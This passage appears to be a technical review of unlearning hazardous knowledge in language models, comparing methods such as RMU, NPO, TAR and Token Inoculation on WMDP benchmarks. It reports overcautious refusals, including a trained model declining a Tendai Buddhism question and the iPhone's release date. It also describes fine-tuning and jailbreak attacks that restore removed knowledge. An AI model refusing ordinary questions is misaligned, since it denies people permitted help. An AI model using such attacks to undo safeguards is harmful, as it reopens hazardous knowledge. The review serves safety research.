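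| Model | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | General-knowledge answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 | 63.8 | 1,720 |
| GradDiff | 27.8 | 46.2 | 505 |
| NPO | 27.7 | 50.6 | 519 |
| SimNPO | 28.4 | 55.8 | 39 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 70.7 | 63.6 | 1,704 |

GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all bring WMDP accuracy close to guessing, but their MMLU losses are large for removing one subject. Of the original model's MMLU accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing, GradDiff lost about 46 percent, NPO 34 percent and SimNPO 21 percent, which is the order their formulas would suggest.

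The ranking changes in the last column, where SimNPO could hardly answer a question in words despite having the best MMLU score of the three. MMLU only requires choosing among four options, which a model can sometimes do when it can no longer write a sensible reply. Fan and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests miss some of the damage from NPO. The order differed again on Zephyr-7B, where SimNPO got 1,332 general-knowledge answers right, compared with 1,591 for the original model and 53 each for GradDiff and NPO.

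Tuning settings seem to matter about as much as the loss formula. After NPO, Zephyr-7B scored 43.7 percent on MMLU in Gu and colleagues' tests but 23.2 percent in Liao and colleagues', although both groups targeted biology. Anyone claiming that one of these methods beats another therefore needs to specify how each was tuned. RMU, a representation-based method, did much less damage in both comparisons, leaving the model with a score of about 57 percent.

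### What should the model say instead?

These losses specify outputs to avoid but not what should replace them, so the model may produce symbols, invent an answer or do something else entirely. For example, Gu and colleagues asked models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, after unlearning. The NPO model produced repeated tokens, while the RMU model made up a description of the drug. The made-up description seems worse for an ordinary user, who has no reason to distrust it.

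Gu and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should be honest about what it has forgotten. By their definition, it should remain useful and honest on retained knowledge, and answer that it doesn't know when asked about forgotten knowledge, even if asked repeatedly. They tested nine existing methods and found that none fully met this definition.

In one test, Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the WMDP biology questions. The NPO model from the table above chose it 71.0 percent of the time. When they replaced the option's text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the model chose it 71.1 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to avoid the first four letters rather than to admit ignorance. When they shuffled the position of the extra option, the NPO model chose it about 20 percent of the time, as expected from guessing. GradDiff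 almost never chose the fifth option in either version, so not every form of gradient ascent has this fault.

By contrast, training a model directly to say "I don't know" barely changed its WMDP accuracy. IDK+AP, the refusal fine-tuning method in the table, lowered it from 71.1 percent to 70.7 percent. The model sometimes claimed ignorance in conversation but still picked the right answer from a list.

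ReVa starts from a model already unlearned with RMU. The model is asked 20 unanswerable questions, with instructions to admit uncertainty, and its average activations just before it replies are recorded. A short further round of training then moves the activations on forget-set text towards that average. ReVa was tested on Zephyr-7B by asking free-form questions about biology, counting how often the model declined, and then asking whether it was really sure it didn't know.

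| Model | Declined at first (%) | Declined and kept to it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then refusal fine-tuning | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |

After ReVa, the model scored 57.6 percent on MMLU, about a point below the original model. ReVa was not useful without the earlier unlearning: the model declined fewer than 3 percent of the questions. The follow-up test is rather easy because a bare "yes" counts as keeping to the refusal, so a model that tends to agree with people would do well. In a longer test with five rounds of rephrased questions, the refusal rate fell from 64 to 25 percent.

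Answering "I don't know" is honest only if unlearning removed the knowledge rather than suppressing it. Gu and colleagues infer forgetting from low multiple-choice accuracy, which can't distinguish removal from suppression.

### Is a reasoned refusal still unlearning?

Liao and colleagues want the model to explain why it won't answer. For each forget text, they have DeepSeek's reasoning model write out some reasoning about why the material is off limits, followed by a refusal that offers a safer topic. They then train the unlearned model to reproduce both, and add a small amount of GradDiff:

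$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta), \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

Here $L_{\text{target}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the written reasoning and refusal. They call the method targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU).

A language model graded the answers from 0 to 10. On biology questions, grades for relevance, refusal and helpfulness averaged 7.0 for TRU, 1.9 for RMU and 0.4 for the original Zephyr-7B. On retained knowledge, TRU's average was almost the same as the original's, because a rise in readability from 5.5 to 7.1 offset drops in specificity from 3.5 to 2.6 and in logic from 3.6 to 2.9. TRU did worse than RMU on the standard measures, scoring 32.7 percent on WMDP biology and 45.8 percent on MMLU, against 31.2 and 57.1 percent for RMU.

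The grading favours refusals by design, so a model retrained without the biology texts would probably get low marks for attempting an answer.

Liao and colleagues regard TRU as unlearning because it includes a gradient-ascent loss to erase the knowledge. When they left out the GradDiff term, the average grade on biology questions fell from 7.0 to 3.0. But this term contains a retain loss as well as gradient ascent, so the experiment doesn't show which one made the difference. They report only the grades for this version, not its WMDP accuracy, which would show how much knowledge the model could still use after refusal training alone.

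The rest of their evidence points towards refusal training, because the model seems to work out whether a rule covers each question, which it would not need to do if it had lost the facts. When they removed the reasoning and kept the refusals, the model refused almost everything. It even declined to explain a term from Tendai Buddhism, saying the question contained sensitive information about pathogens. The reasoning therefore lets the model tell permitted questions from forbidden ones. In another experiment, on made-up authors, they widened the forbidden subject from author profiles to personal information. The model then refused to say when the first iPhone came out, reasoning that the date might be personal information about a product.

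TRU's refusals held up in some tests. Translating the questions into Spanish or Russian, adding known jailbreak prompts, and briefly retraining on 5 or 15 forget texts each lowered the average grade by less than 0.7 points. These tests measured only the refusals, not whether the model still had the knowledge.

TRU is more accurately described as refusal training with a little gradient-based unlearning added, although it counts as unlearning under Fan and colleagues' broad usage, which includes refusal training. Developers should therefore expect it to protect a model about as well as refusal training does. That may be enough for a hosted chatbot, but the two brief retraining tests reveal little about what knowledge an open-weight version would retain after someone trained the refusals away.

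## How does representation-based unlearning work in language models?

Representation-based unlearning targets a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, instead of the words it predicts. Training pushes the activations away from their usual values on text the model should forget and keeps them close to those values on other text. The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark.

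### RMU step by step

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks one layer, $\ell$, to intervene at. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last and chose layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 in the larger Yi-34B, all fairly early layers.

Next, the developer draws a random direction $u$, which stays fixed throughout training. It is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, with as many entries as the layer's activation, rescaled so that its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is 1.

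Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ on token $t$ in the model under training, and $h_0(t)$ for the activation in the frozen copy. For a forget text of $L_f$ tokens, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t} \left\| h_\theta(t) - c\,u \right\|^2$$

which is the average squared distance between the activations and the point $c\,u$. For a retain text of $L_r$ tokens, the retain loss is the average squared distance from the original activations:

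$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t} \left\| h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \right\|^2$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The constant $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and so how large the activations on forget text become. The constant $\alpha$ sets how heavily training penalises changes to the activations on retain text. Li and colleagues used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B but $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$ for Yi-34B, so one model's settings are a poor guide to another's.

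Training changes only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, which saves memory. Within those layers, it changes only the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activation separately. Researchers think MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge. A few hundred updates are enough. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, Li and colleagues alternated between the two forget sets.

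Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, RMU's forget loss has a lower bound of zero, which it reaches when every activation equals the target $c\,u$. Its gradient with respect to the activation is $2(h_\theta - c\,u)$, which shrinks as the activation approaches the target.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the activation on a forget token is $(1, 2)$, the random direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 5$. The target is then $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, and the forget loss is

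$$(1-3)^2 + (2-4)^2 = 8$$

If training moves the activation halfway, to $(2, 3)$, the loss drops to 2.

The same weight changes also affect other text. Suppose they shift the activation on a retain token from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 1.1)$. The squared distance is only 0.01, but with $\alpha = 100$ it adds 1 to the total loss. A shift twice as large would add 4. Training therefore allows a small shift on retain text if it reduces the forget loss by more than the added penalty, but a large shift requires a much larger reduction.

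As the activation moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 4)$, its direction turns by only about 10 degrees, while its length more than doubles, from 2.24 to 5. In a real model the direction would usually change much more, but only the length seems to matter. Li and colleagues called the first version of their method CuT, and in it they steered activations towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. They then found that the effect came from the greater length, not the direction, and replaced the chosen direction with a random one without reducing performance.

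Their explanation is that later layers have trouble processing such large activations. One plausible reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which all later layers read. If the total is already enormous, an addition of ordinary size hardly changes it, so the later layers can do little to work out an answer.

Moving activations toward a random target does not determine how the model will reply instead. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* describes LUNAR, which moves them to a region where the model responds that it cannot answer, and reports that this produces coherent replies.

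### What RMU did to Zephyr-7B

Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity but left chemistry alone. All figures below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
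| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

The overall MMLU score barely reflects the losses in virology and computer security. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so even a 26-point fall in one subject of average size lowers the total by less than half a point. RMU removed 84 percent of the model's accuracy above guessing on the hazardous WMDP biology questions, 97 percent on MMLU's introductory virology questions, and half on its computer security questions.

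Larger models followed the same pattern. Yi-34B's score fell from 84 to 46 percent in computer security and from 57.2 to 22.3 percent in virology, while its overall MMLU score dropped by only two points.

The choice of retain set partly explains this. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as the retain set, but RMU performed better with general Wikipedia articles, because text close to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it had unlearned. Using the Wikipedia articles instead left the model's knowledge of introductory virology unprotected.

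RMU was still far more precise than the three methods that Li and colleagues compared it with. Of the three, SCRUB lowered the biology score the most, but only to 43.8 percent, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the original model got 7.33, the RMU model 7.10 and the SCRUB model 1.43. The comparison is a little unfair, since SCRUB and one of the other methods, SSD, were designed for image classifiers.

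The researchers tested whether the model still held the answers internally by training a simple classifier to pick the correct option from its activations. At every layer, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing. However, when they used an early version of the method on Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr was made from, further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score. They concede that RMU, which changes just three layers, may hide knowledge more than remove it.

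### Why unlearning one fact disturbs others

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) trace both the collateral damage and the easy recovery to the fact that training can make an answer less likely without removing the knowledge behind it. A model trained not to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France might lose that fact, but it might instead lose the meaning of "capital" or the habit of following "is" with an answer. In a small Llama model, they found that an update meant to unlearn the French capital disrupted the Spanish one 84 percent as strongly as the French one, compared with around 10 percent or lower for facts about salt or diamonds.

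The mathematics of a training step explains the overlap. Let $a$ be the activation entering a matrix of weights $W$ in an MLP, and let $g$ be the desired change in the output. Leaving out the step size, the update for one token is $\Delta W = g\,a^{\top}$. Now suppose that some other text produces an incoming activation $b$. The update changes the output on that text by

$$\Delta W\, b = g\,(a \cdot b)$$

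where the dot product $a \cdot b$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The more $a$ and $b$ have in common, the more the second text suffers.

In two dimensions again, let the first entry represent biology in general and the second a single hazardous fact. The forget text has $a = (3, 1)$ and a harmless biology text has $b = (3, 0)$. The intended effect on the forget text is $a \cdot a = 10$, and the effect on the harmless text is $a \cdot b = 9$, which is 90 percent as large.

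CIR deletes the shared part of $a$ before computing the update, which leaves $a' = (0, 1)$. The effect on the harmless text is then $a' \cdot b = 0$. The effect on the forget text is $a' \cdot a = 1$, all of which comes from the hazardous fact. This is a tenth of what it was, so the training needs larger steps or more of them.

### How CIR finds the shared directions

In a real model nobody can read off which entries are general and which are specific. Sondej and Yang use frequency as a guide: whatever recurs across many texts is probably irrelevant to any single fact. For each MLP they collect the activations on the forget set, take the average, and compute the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They subtract the part of each activation that lies along the average to get $a'$, and then the part along the first $k$ components $v_i$:

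$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

They treat the gradients $g$ the same way. They chose 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients, though anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well.

CIR also uses a different loss from RMU. It minimises $m \cdot m_0$, divided by a constant that puts all layers on the same scale, where $m$ is an MLP's current output on the forget text and $m_0$ is its original output. Minimisation stops at zero, when the new output has no component along the old one. The loss has no distant target, so the activations don't have to become large. Sondej and Yang found that losses that let activations grow did more damage for the same amount of unlearning. A second loss keeps the residual stream close to its original values on harmless text from the same field.

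The frequency assumption suits facts better than behavioral tendencies. A tendency to deceive, for example, may rely on representations that appear everywhere. Sondej and Yang leave that problem to future work.

### How strong is the evidence for CIR?

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. From WMDP they selected 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions that had short answers and that the model already answered correctly more often than chance. For the forget set, they had GPT-4.1 write a few plain sentences stating the fact behind each question. They stopped unlearning once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. They then retrained the model on other facts from the same field and recorded the highest accuracy it regained on the tested facts.

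The researchers compared CIR with gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, which pushes activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Under the same 0.1 percent limit, neither method lowered accuracy by more than a point, so the researchers raised their limit to 3 percent. After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the better of the two methods in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. The NeurIPS abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives 30 times for biology and 6 for cybersecurity.

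Such ratios can mislead because they grow without limit as the rival method's effect approaches zero. If the rival lowers accuracy by half a point, a 15-point drop is 30 times as large. Absolute scores are more informative. After retraining, a model treated with a simpler version of CIR, without retain training, scored 51 percent in biology and 41 percent in cybersecurity, which is well above guessing, though the full version did better. The claim that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less also reflects the two stopping limits the researchers chose.

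Across 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that retraining could undo only the unlearning that happened after the model's loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1 percent. This fits the shared-directions explanation, since an attacker's training text would repair any general knowledge that unlearning had broken. However, they found the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error, so somebody should check it on other models.

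Sondej and Yang did not compare CIR with RMU or test it on chemistry. CIR's task was also easier in one respect, because it trained on sentences stating the facts in the test, whereas RMU trained on research papers and code without access to the questions. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can make a model forget listed facts, but it provides little evidence about related facts that nobody listed. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, using datasets that would themselves be dangerous to publish.

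### A direct comparison with RMU

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) fills some of these gaps. Its method follows the same principle but dampens the shared directions in proportion to their strength instead of deleting them. The paper tests it on three models, including Qwen 3.5 9B and a mixture-of-experts model, and compares it with RMU, NPO, SimNPO and two other methods. Each method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by the same small amount.

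In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest activation directions in the biology forget set accounted for 36 percent of the variation in activations on harmless biology text. Those directions corresponded to common English words and broad terms such as "virus". Of the weight change that a fine-tuning attack made across the analysed directions, 34 percent was in these 50. The share was 33 to 41 percent for the older unlearning methods and about 6 percent for RepSelect. The older methods therefore made much of their change where an attacker's retraining would repair it.

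After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the hazardous answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method, and MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original. This test is fairer than CIR's because every method worked under the same limit and had its settings tuned against the same attack. It still covers only facts listed for removal. The biology forget set has 567 sentences, three for each of 189 questions, and the retraining and test sets together also have 189 questions, so the model seems to have trained on paraphrases of every fact in the test.

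A follow-up experiment suggested that RepSelect works better if the developer finds the shared directions in harmless text instead of the forget set. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning starts from that idea.

### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, begins with harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, such as a request to verify a security patch. The method, OBU for short, runs these through the model, collects the activations entering a weight matrix, and finds the directions that account for 95 percent of their squared length. Those directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, define a protected subspace. OBU then filters every weight change through

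$$P = I - VV^{\top}, \qquad W' = W + \Delta W\,P$$

For any activation $b$ inside the protected subspace, $Pb = 0$, so $W'b = Wb$ and the output doesn't change. In the earlier example, protecting the first axis turns $(3, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, as CIR did. The two methods get their directions from different sources, and OBU doesn't modify the gradients.

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only activations in the subspace. It does not protect the 5 percent that falls outside, or harmless questions whose activations differ from those of the questions in the sample.

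Ronchetti applied the filter to the last quarter of the model's layers, in the part that carries the results of attention. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens. One version trains a small add-on to the weights by a bounded form of gradient ascent on WMDP's cybersecurity forget set, then merges it into the model. The other edits the weights in a single calculation that subtracts the main directions of the hazardous text, except where they are protected. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four models, each with 3 or 4 billion weights.

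| Model | WMDP cyber: original | Trained | Edited | MMLU: original | Trained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 52.4 | 32.3 | 41.1 |

OBU barely affected the knowledge that WMDP measures in the first three models. It had more effect in Granite, but the trained version damaged the model generally, removing 77 percent of its accuracy above guessing on WMDP and 73 percent on MMLU.

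OBU looks better when the measure is willingness to answer. After training, Qwen complied with 3.9 percent of hazardous requests, down from 22.5 percent, and still complied with every matched harmless request. Gemma's compliance with hazardous requests fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. SmolLM3, which almost never refused before training, still answered nearly everything. Ronchetti infers that the training makes existing refusals more likely without erasing the underlying facts, which makes OBU more like refusal training than knowledge removal.

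The near-perfect scores on harmless requests measure only whether the model answered, not whether its answer was correct. Granite still complied with 99.8 percent of these requests after losing most of its general knowledge.

Ronchetti reports that Qwen's WMDP score did not recover over 100 steps of retraining, but it had fallen by only about a point, so there was little to recover. Ronchetti worked alone with small models, which may excuse the remaining gaps, though they are large. The paper does not compare OBU with RMU or NPO, run unlearning on biology or chemistry text, or test a model with more than 4 billion weights. Ronchetti did train a version of Qwen without the filter but gives no MMLU score for it, so it is unclear how much general ability the filter saved.

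The Granite results also cast some doubt on the idea behind the method, that hazardous and ordinary knowledge occupy mostly separate directions in those layers. When Ronchetti widened the protected subspace to cover 99 percent of the harmless activations, the trained model's MMLU score recovered to 43.3 percent, but its WMDP score also rose, to 33.3 percent. If the directions were mostly separate, the wider protection should have restored the MMLU score without raising the WMDP score.

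## Can chemical weapons knowledge be removed without removing chemistry?

Although WMDP includes chemistry, Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted that the benefits of unlearning chemistry justified the harm to a model's general capabilities. A model that has "unlearned WMDP" may therefore still have all its chemical knowledge. After RMU removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge, the chemistry score stayed at 45.8 percent in Zephyr-7B and fell from 55.2 to 54.7 percent in Mixtral-8x7B and from 58.6 to 55.4 percent in Yi-34B. SSD, a rival method, lowered Zephyr's chemistry score to 33.8 percent, but only because it damaged the model generally, reducing its MMLU score from 58.1 to 40.7 percent.

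### Why chemistry is hard to divide

Li and colleagues did not test their doubt experimentally, but their benchmark gives it some support. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 (31 percent) cover the basic science of the materials and their properties. The equivalent share in cybersecurity is 14 percent, and the biology questions have no such category. They also found that questions within a single chemistry topic varied widely in hazard, so they collected questions close to the boundary, where an unlearning method would have to be most precise.

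The benefit may also be smaller. The threat model for chemistry emphasises practical obstacles, such as working without a regulated laboratory's suppliers and equipment, and a model's factual knowledge helps with only some of these.

As a harmless example of the overlap, suppose a developer wants a model to forget only how to make isoamyl acetate, the compound that gives banana sweets their flavour. Students often make it in class by reacting an acid with an alcohol and purifying the product. The same type of reaction produces polyester and some medicines, the purification techniques are routine in industry, and the starting materials have many other uses. Fire crews and warehouse staff need the safety data because the liquid is flammable.

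Removing any of these pieces would take useful knowledge away from people who have no interest in banana flavouring. If the developer leaves them all in, the model can reconstruct the method, since the compound's name indicates which acid and which alcohol it comes from. Only a short combination of individually ordinary facts is specific to the target.

The example probably overstates the problem for weapons. A classroom preparation follows easily from general principles, but a difficult one may also depend on specialist detail. That detail is the most plausible target for unlearning, because a model could lose it and still be useful to a chemistry teacher or a poisons unit. A developer would need a forget set that isolates the detail, and Li and colleagues describe none for chemistry.

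### What a WMDP chemistry score means

Developers do use the chemistry questions for measurement. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), open-weight models score between 58.6 and 78.2 percent on them. The company's own model, Beam, scores 62.4 percent. The top three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, are only about five questions apart. GPT-4 scored 64.7 percent when Li and colleagues tested it in 2024.

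Software scores the test by reading the probability the model gives to each of the letters A to D and taking the most probable letter as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can score well even if it would refuse the same question in conversation. Reflection AI notes that the score measures knowledge, not the strength of a model's safeguards. It also cautions that a higher score doesn't by itself show an operational ability to make chemical weapons, because the test doesn't show whether a model can combine what it knows over many steps or whether it would help if asked.

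The mix of questions adds another problem. A model that knew all 127 general questions and guessed at the other 281 would score, on average,

$$\frac{127 + 0.25 \times 281}{408} \approx 48\%$$

A model could therefore score 48 percent with no specialist knowledge. A model that scores 78.2 percent must have answered at least 68 percent of the other questions correctly, so the leading models know more than the basics. Most unlearning experiments use smaller models that start much closer to 48 percent. If their scores fall to 25 percent, they could have lost mostly general chemistry knowledge, and the total score isn't enough to tell whether they did.

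Reflection AI rates Beam's chemical weapons risk as "Limited", the label it uses when a model adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. It based this rating on the WMDP result and an outside evaluation, along with broader considerations such as practical barriers to misuse. The safety work it describes consists of data filtering and further training, including training to refuse, with no unlearning. Comparing a new model with its competitors is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it would not show whether all of the models had become more dangerous.

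### Training against simulated retraining

Within months, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) published the experiment that Li and colleagues had declined to run. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they unlearned chemistry, biology and cybersecurity separately in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They mainly wanted to know whether the unlearning would survive retraining.

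Ordinary unlearning makes a model bad at hazardous text as it stands. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is meant to make it *still* bad at hazardous text after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Training starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning, and then repeats a cycle:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
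3. Adjust the original model so that the next attacked copy will do worse, while keeping its performance on harmless text.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these cycles. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$ on weights $\theta$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

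The first term averages, over many attacks, a loss that is low when the attacked copy performs badly on hazardous text. The second combines the usual training loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the activations on that text, much like RMU's retain loss. Computing exactly how a small change to $\theta$ would affect all 64 steps of an attack is impractical, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed addition to the weights and applies the gradient computed for the attacked copy directly to the original.

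The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When the researchers maximised the attacker's own loss, which is gradient ascent again, the model learned to make that loss shoot up for the first few steps, but the attack then recovered and succeeded. Maximising the entropy of the copy's predictions, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, worked better and eventually held the attack back at every step. Entropy can't rise any further once every possible next token is equally likely, so this objective also has a natural stopping point.

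The table shows the percentage of chemistry questions answered correctly. LLMU is an older method based on gradient ascent. The last column is an average over 24 fine-tuning attacks. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps, far more than the 64 used in training.

| Method | MMLU, other subjects | WMDP chemistry before attacks | WMDP chemistry after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
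| LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |

RMU brought the chemistry score close to guessing and lowered the model's scores in other subjects by less than a point, which partly answers Li and colleagues' worry about general capabilities. But fine-tuning restored about 91 percent of what RMU had removed. TAR was the first method whose score did not recover on average after fine-tuning, but the model lost 11.7 points in other subjects. This is 27 percent of its accuracy above guessing, a large loss for removing part of one science.

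None of these figures measures the effect on ordinary chemistry. Tamirisa and colleagues tested retained ability on the MMLU subjects *unrelated* to the target, which left out the subjects that unlearning was most likely to damage. The original model's score of 47.8 percent is also just under what general knowledge and guessing could produce. The experiment shows that training can make a low WMDP score hard to reverse, but not whether the model lost specialist chemistry or the kind taught in school.

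The average over 24 attacks also overstates TAR's protection, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied for some attacks unlike those in its training, though they expected further work to fix this. They did not try to defend against cleverly worded prompts, and they assumed an attacker with far less computing power than it takes to train a model from scratch. TAR is better seen as making attacks harder than as ruling them out. Two years later, Casper and colleagues still hoped for no more than this from such safeguards.

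### A more selective attempt

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) introduces MANSU, a method that tries to reduce the collateral damage by changing only the parts of the model most responsible for hazardous answers. It feeds the model pairs of clean and corrupted questions and traces which layers account for the difference in the model's answers. It then applies gradient ascent to the ten most important layers, skips the individual weights that matter most for the retain set, and penalises changes to the model's predictions on retain text. Finally, it enlarges very small weight changes so that they survive when the model is compressed.

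They tested all three WMDP subjects, including chemistry. These are some of their chemistry results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before compression. The retain split contains questions the model should still be able to answer.

| Method | WMDP chemistry, forget split (%) | Retain split (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3 | 53.3 | 60.3 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 26.9 | 53.8 |
| SimNPO | 23.3 | 24.1 | 19.5 |
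| LUNAR | 48.1 | 47.9 | 57.1 |
| MANSU | 33.3 | 39.8 | 58.4 |

NPO and SimNPO wiped out accuracy on the retain split almost as thoroughly as on the forget split, while LUNAR hardly changed accuracy on either. MANSU separated the two splits best, removing 71 percent of the model's accuracy above guessing on the forget split and 48 percent on the retain split. Sadhu and colleagues say a successful method should keep performance on the retain set within 2 points of the original. MANSU fails that standard in chemistry, where retain accuracy fell 13.5 points, although they present it as the first method to satisfy all their requirements.

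How much of the retain split a model should keep is debatable, because the split also appears to consist of WMDP questions, all of which Li and colleagues wrote as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. If so, some of the spillover may be desirable. The MMLU column doesn't resolve this either, because the total would barely change if a model lost the benchmark's two chemistry subjects, high-school and college chemistry. Reporting those two scores separately would be an easy way to find out what chemical unlearning does to chemistry knowledge.

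The results also weaken the case for using biology experiments to predict how methods will perform and rank in chemistry. On the same Llama model, plain gradient ascent cut the biology score from 76.3 to 26.0 percent and ruined the model's general knowledge, but it cut the chemistry score only from 53.3 to 49.3 percent and left MMLU at 55.0 percent. NPO lowered the score further in chemistry, where it fell to chance, than in biology, where it fell only to 44.3 percent. Tuning may explain some of these differences.

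### Keeping the knowledge and marking it

If hazardous and ordinary knowledge are this entangled, a developer could try to separate them in the model's behaviour instead of its weights. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that developers should leave the knowledge in place because a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must refuse to give.

Token Inoculation has two stages. In the first, the model continues its basic training on text in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. Software selects these sentences by comparing each sentence in the text with two groups of examples, one about manipulating pathogens and one about clinical matters. In the second stage, the model learns to answer each hazardous question when the marker is present and to refuse the same question when it is absent. The company that runs the model never gives the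 marker to the public, so ordinary users should get the refusal.

Lee and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, although they name chemical synthesis as a typical case of the problem. Their biology data is still relevant to unlearning any science, because their software marked only 40.5 percent of the sentences in the biology forget set as hazardous. The cut-off is a matter of choice, but the figure suggests that methods like RMU train a model to forget a lot of text that isn't hazardous.

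In the main comparison, on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Token Inoculation lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.2 to 17.9 percent and the average on a selection of MMLU subjects from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. RMU reached 22.9 and 72.7 percent. Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into one number, the harmonic mean of

$$1 - \frac{W}{W_0} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{X}{X_0}$$

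where $W$ is the WMDP biology score, $X$ is the MMLU virology score, and $W_0$ and $X_0$ are the original model's scores. Token Inoculation gets 0.83 and RMU 0.69.

This measure is unfair to unlearning because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses can score far below the 25 percent that guessing produces. A perfectly unlearned model, which had lost all its hazardous knowledge but kept all its virology, would get $1 - 25/79.2 = 0.68$ for safety and 1 for usefulness if it guessed when it didn't know. Its combined score would be 0.81, slightly below Token Inoculation's.

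A second experiment avoids this problem by removing the answer options, so the model has to reply in its own words. Language models graded the replies and flagged any reply to a hazardous question that contained actionable detail, such as procedures or quantities, whether or not it was correct. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Hazardous questions: correct | Refused | Actionable detail | Virology questions: correct | Refused |
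|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training only | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
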